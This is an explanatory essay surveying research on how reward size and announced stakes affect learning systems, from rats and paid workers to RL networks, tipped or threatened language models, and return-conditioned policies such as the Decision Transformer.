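Some networks learn poorly even when rewards still differ and the policy still explores. In 2022 Evgenii Nikishin and colleagues described a primacy bias, in which early experience does lasting damage. They made an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot perform 100,000 updates on its first 100 steps of experience, then trained it normally. The agent failed to recover, but a fresh network learned well from the data the agent had collected, so the fault was in the original network. Periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the agent's past experience improved performance on several benchmarks.

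That experiment varied the amount of early training, not the size of the reward. Research on the wider problem, called loss of plasticity, gives some reason to think size matters. Clare Lyle and colleagues reported in 2022 that the damage was particularly serious in tasks where rewards were rare, and in 2024 that training a network to predict large values could make it worse at learning new ones. These values can grow even when the reward function stays the same, because a better policy collects more reward. Schaul and colleagues found that the scale of returns changed greatly during training in many Atari games.

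Small rewards may also cause damage, since Wu and colleagues found more apparently dead units with a reward scale of 0.5 than with larger ones. But the number of dead units is an imperfect measure of harm. When they compared learning rates, some networks with more dead units earned higher returns, perhaps because those networks had more units than they needed.

### When a large reward becomes a small one

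Animals can perform worse after a reward is reduced than if they had never received the larger one. *Behavioural responses to unexpected changes in reward quality* describes an experiment, published in 1942, in which Leo Crespi trained rats to run along an alley for food. After he cut a large reward to a small one, the rats ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small one. Psychologists call this successive negative contrast. The comparison group is essential because rats that only adjusted to the smaller reward would also slow down, but no further than that group's speed.

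Daniel (2025), in *Are mice a bad model for successive negative contrast?*, reports that the difference in Crespi's rats peaked four to six trials after the cut. In the usual modern test, rats drink a 32 percent sugar solution for ten days and then a 4 percent one. They drink less of the weak solution than rats that have only ever had the weak one, and recover over several days. *Bar press durations as a reliable and robust measure* reports that rats cut from four food pellets to one held a lever down longer than before, while rats that had always received one pellet showed no clear change.

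The contrast effect does not appear reliably in all animals. Daniel tested 64 mice with several strengths of sugar solution and found no contrast. *Negative mood affects the expression of negative but not positive emotions* had reported contrast in how mice grouped their licks. Daniel objects that the study averaged each mouse's results over several sessions, but averaging repeated measurements of one animal is normally legitimate, so the earlier result still deserves some weight.

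People also react badly to pay cuts. Sebastian Kube and colleagues reported in 2013 that workers who expected 15 euros an hour for cataloguing library books, but were paid 10, entered over 20 percent fewer books than workers who were paid 15. However, no group had expected 10 euros from the start, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the cut from that of lower pay. The experiment in which cookie tasters became careless after unexpectedly losing their payment is closer to Crespi's experiment with rats, because it also included people who had never been paid.

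A policy might show something similar if training standardises rewards using the average and standard deviation of past rewards. Suppose running earns 10, stopping earns 0, and the policy runs 90 percent of the time. The average reward is 9 and the standard deviation is 3, so running has a standardised reward of 0.33. If the designer cuts the reward for running to 4, its standardised reward drops to −1.67 until the average and standard deviation adjust. If running had always earned 4, its standardised reward would still be 0.33.

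Each time the policy runs, the update now makes running less likely, even though running is still the better choice. The policy need not stop running, because stopping has a standardised reward of −3, and the occasional updates after stopping strongly favour running. In a simple policy-gradient method, the average update still favours running, but only 40 percent as strongly as in the policy that always earned 4. Performance might therefore dip by chance in some training runs, but the dip should fade as the averages adjust. GRPO should not have this problem, because it compares each answer only with others scored at the same time.

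It is unclear whether anyone has tested this prediction directly. Henderson et al. and Luo compared reward scales that stayed fixed throughout a run, which cannot reveal a contrast effect. PopArt's collapses in *Asterix* show that a sudden change in rewards can upset running estimates, but they were caused by a single penalty of a million points, not a lasting cut. A proper test would copy Crespi's design by reducing the reward partway through training and comparing the policy with one trained on the smaller reward from the start.

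## Telling a trained model how much is at stake

A trained language model can read about a reward before it starts a task. Adding "I'll tip you $1,000" to a prompt changes none of its parameters, so any effect must come from how the model responds to the words. The promised tip is the closest machine counterpart to the bonus offered in India because it is an announced incentive rather than a training signal, although the model never receives the money.

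### Tips, fines and threats

The idea spread in December 2023, when a ChatGPT user named Vogel asked for code and added a remark about tipping. According to eDiscovery Today's *GPT-4 is Getting Lazier* (2023), responses were 11 percent longer than average after an offer of $200, 6 percent longer after $20, and 2 percent shorter after "I won't tip, by the way". Vogel ran the experiment only five times, and a longer answer is not necessarily better. Search Engine Journal reported that researchers who had tested 26 prompting strategies claimed that offering a tip improved responses by up to 45 percent.

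The blogger Max Woolf (minimaxir, 2024) offered GPT-3.5 various tips and bonuses for writing stories of exactly 200 characters, and collected 100 stories for each offer. Lengths were closer to the target with a $500 tip or a $100,000 bonus than with no tip, but a $1,000 tip made the average story longer. Most of the differences could have been due to chance. When he had GPT-4 write articles and rate their quality, he found no pattern, and he called the evidence inconclusive.

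Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, ran a much larger test. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, 198 doctoral-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts. One prompt added nothing to the question, one offered a $1,000 tip, and another offered a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy.

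Neither tips nor threats had a meaningful overall effect, even though one tip was a billion times larger than the other. Of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark, 5 were statistically significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro. Chance alone would produce about two on each. Some of these differences had little to do with stakes. A prompt written as an email about shutting the model down lowered scores because two Gemini models replied to the email instead of answering the question. Another prompt raised one model's MMLU-Pro score by nearly 10 points. It promised a billion dollars, but it also told the model that it was an expert, that its mother had cancer and that its predecessor had been killed for careless work.

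Meincke and colleagues also report swings of up to 36 percentage points on single questions, and describe these swings as real but unpredictable. Many of them may be due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 attempts has a standard error of about 14 points, so a few swings of 36 points are likely among hundreds of questions.

### Newer tests and what they could detect

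Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort in people, including a version of the MIT adding task. Average accuracy across the tasks was 68.1 percent when the models were told they would receive no payment and 68.6 percent when they were promised $0.50 for each correct answer. The published tables contain several p-values above 1, which is impossible, but the averages are close enough to show without them that the promised payment made little difference.

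Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, instead varied the stakes by changing the outcome that a winning entry in an imaginary competition would fund. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people from a particular country, and used the choices to estimate how strongly each model preferred each outcome. The models then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for the competition. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Other language models judged the entries without knowing what had been promised.

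Entries written for a highly preferred outcome beat those written for a less preferred one 51.2 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 48.7 to 53.6. A larger gap in preference did not produce a larger advantage. The models did no better when a strongly preferred outcome was at stake than when no outcome was, and letting them reason before writing essays made no difference.

The last column of the table gives the smallest effect that each test would have detected 80% of the time, estimated from the test's reported uncertainty.

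| Test | Stakes compared | Result | Smallest effect it would probably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues (one model on GPQA) | $1,000 or $1 trillion with no offer | No meaningful overall change | About 3.6 percentage points |
| Belotti and colleagues (all models and tasks) | $0.50 per correct answer with no pay | 0.5 points higher | About 2 percentage points |
| Zhou and Ackerman (all models and tasks) | Strongly preferred outcome with a less preferred one | Won 51.2% of comparisons | Winning about 53.5% |

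These tests would therefore have detected a drop of similar size to the one in India, where the share of very good results fell by about 19 percentage points. They could have missed an effect of one or two points, or opposite effects in different models.

These tests are weaker evidence about an inverted U, in which performance rises and then falls as the stakes grow. Belotti and colleagues tested only one amount, and Meincke and colleagues tested only two. Zhou and Ackerman tested a wide range, but their trend analysis fits a straight line, which could miss a rise followed by an equal fall. None of the tests included the strongest models now available.

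Belotti and colleagues overstate the case when they explain their result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation. Many of their models could vary how long they reasoned before answering, although the experiment capped their output at 2,048 tokens. Zhou and Ackerman also found that a direct appeal to do well improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, and that entries written after the appeal won 76.8 percent of comparisons. Some of that advantage may have come from length, since the appeal made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the judges tended to prefer longer ones. The models could still clearly change their output in ways the judges noticed, but the promised outcomes did not lead them to do so.

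### Claims of an inverted U

In *StressPrompt*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report that language models perform best under moderate stress, as the Yerkes–Dodson law predicts for people. They wrote 100 prompts based on psychological theories of stress, had 20 people rate the stress level of each from 1 to 10, and placed the prompts before questions from standard benchmarks. In their main example, Llama-3-8B's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 0.04 at stress level 1 to 2.93 at level 6 and declined at higher levels.

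If these scores are percentages, the model failed almost every question at both levels. A prompt could produce a gain that small just by getting the model to put its answers in the expected format. The prompts for different stress levels also differed in wording and in the situations they described.

A prompt's wording can greatly affect results. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tested how often three small models gave way on factual questions under pressure, using 12 prompts written by two authors. The rate varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 8 to 13 percentage points. If Shen and colleagues' prompts varied by 10 points and each stress level had ten of them, the difference between two levels would have a standard error of about 4.5 points from wording alone. The tasks were different, so this estimate is rough, but it shows that a curve could easily appear by chance.

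The tone of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy even when nothing is at stake. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*, describes a Pennsylvania State University test in which GPT-4o answered 84.8 percent of questions correctly after very rude prompts, four points more than after very polite ones. The test had only 50 questions, so the difference was two questions. A convincing test of stakes would change only the amount at stake in a prompt and repeat the comparison with many different wordings.

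*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) reports another inverted U, in a simulated world where language-model agents had to spend resources on upkeep. They made 29 trades when upkeep was moderate and 11 or 12 when it was low. When it was extreme, all social behaviour stopped within 5 to 12 turns. But the number of trades measures cooperation rather than skill, and raising the upkeep also changed the agents' situation. Agents with plenty have little reason to trade, and those that quickly run out of resources may have no chance to.

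That distinction also appears in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), which compared two kinds of incentive for models across six tasks. Some prompts only stated that the model's performance mattered. Other incentives changed the payoffs within the task, for example by subtracting an expected penalty in a bargaining game, and these shifted behaviour 2.3 to 18 times as much. A penalty for lying in a negotiation can make honesty the better move, whereas a tip for a correct answer doesn't change which answer is correct.

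### Imitation and belief

Language models learn from text in which people work harder for money and make mistakes under pressure, so a model might reproduce either pattern without having anything to gain or lose. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues found signs of imitation in models' descriptions of themselves in *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026). Five models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks, and their ratings partly matched people's guesses about what would motivate a human (a correlation of 0.47). The models also reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a language model cannot do.

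Promising $1,000 raised these ratings, but its effect on the work varied between models. Threatening a loss usually had more effect than promising a gain, as it often does with people. Prompts that called a task pointless reliably made the work worse. But one of them also told the model that there was "no point in trying hard", and a model might do worse after reading that because it follows instructions, whether or not it resembles a discouraged person.

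Belotti and colleagues tested imitation more directly by telling the models that they were human participants in an experiment. Accuracy was 68.6 percent with and without the fifty-cent bonus. If the models were imitating people who try harder for pay, the bonus should have raised their accuracy here. The bonus is too small to make most people choke, though, so the experiment does not test whether a model would imitate someone under severe pressure.

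The models may also have had no reason to believe the offers. Few people would believe an offer of a trillion dollars for answering a physics question, and a model has no way to spend the money. Højmark and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on documents about what their grader rewarded, and this changed the models' behaviour. Researchers could use the same method to vary the size of the reward described, but nobody seems to have tried it. The prompt experiments therefore show that mentioning a large reward has little effect on most models, but they don't show how a model would respond to stakes it believed in.

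### Policies that take a target as input

Some policies receive a number that represents reward, and its size matters a lot. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to imitate recorded attempts at a task, both good and bad. Before each recorded action, the network received the return from that point to the end of the attempt. It learned to predict the action from this number and the recent history, without using advantages or policy-gradient updates.

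During training, the policy is given the return that the episode actually went on to earn. When the policy is in use, nobody knows the future return, so the user supplies a target instead. If the target is 100 and the first action earns 3, the program lowers the target to 97, and it keeps subtracting rewards until the episode ends.

Giving a trained model a target return often works. Chen and colleagues found that the returns their policy achieved were strongly correlated with the targets, and almost equal to them in the Atari game *Pong* and on two simulated walking robots. In *Seaquest*, another Atari game, the policy beat the best score in its training data when given a target above that score.

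But performance can collapse when the target return is higher than anything in the data, as Nguyen, Zheng and Grover found in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They tested the Decision Transformer and a simpler network called RvS, always with an expert's return as the target. In the table, 100 is expert performance and 0 is random behaviour. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as the expert, and "replay" data come from the whole training history of a policy trained to that level.

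| Robot and training data | RvS | RvS with a correction | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 |
| HalfCheetah, replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 83.4 | 91.1 | 87.2 |
| Walker2d, replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 |
| Hopper, replay | 87.7 | 87.7 | 56.4 |

When RvS was trained on the HalfCheetah replay data, asking it for expert performance produced behaviour no better than random. The same request was much less likely to fail when the data included expert runs. With Hopper, an ambitious target did not cause a collapse.

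### Why asking for more can produce less

Training teaches the network which actions go with the returns in its data, but does not limit what it does when given other returns. Suppose the robot pushes a joint with a force of 0.2 in runs with a return of 10, and 0.8 in runs with a return of 40. A straight line through these points gives a force of 2 for a target return of 100, which may be far more than the robot can use. Real networks fit more complicated curves, but these are no more reliable beyond the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a target "an extrapolation request".

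The Decision Transformer was less prone to collapse, apparently because it receives the target and the state as separate inputs and can base its action mainly on the state. When Nguyen, Zheng and Grover combined the two into one input, performance fell quickly at targets higher than the returns in the data. To correct RvS, they trained it more often on the best runs. They also raised the stated returns of those runs by random amounts while keeping the actions the same, so the network learned to respond to an impossibly high target by imitating the best runs.

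A policy that ignores an excessive target avoids a collapse but does not produce the requested result. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives an example in which the data contain two first actions, both followed by a return of 1, although a return of 2 is possible. When the target is 2, the policy has no matching data, so it uses what it learned for 1 and chooses between the two actions at random.

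A simple precaution is to set the target return no higher than the best return in the data. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) uses this limit on several benchmarks. But no single rule for choosing the target worked best for RvS. On one Walker2d data set, the best target tried was only 80 percent of the highest recorded return.

A high target can also lower a policy's average return even when the training data includes runs that reached it, if results depend on luck. Suppose a safe action always earns 5, while a gamble earns 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. A policy given a target of 5 imitates the runs that earned 5, so it takes the safe action. If the target is 10, it imitates the runs that earned 10, all of which gambled, and its average return falls to 1.

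Performance can therefore rise and then fall as the target increases, much as it is supposed to do when people choke, but the cause is different. A bonus gives a person a reason to do well at a task that stays the same, whereas the target determines which recorded behaviour the policy imitates, and the policy gains nothing by reaching it. The HalfCheetah results also suggest that better training data can move the point at which performance collapses. Professional golfers, by contrast, miss valuable putts slightly more often even though they have holed many like them.
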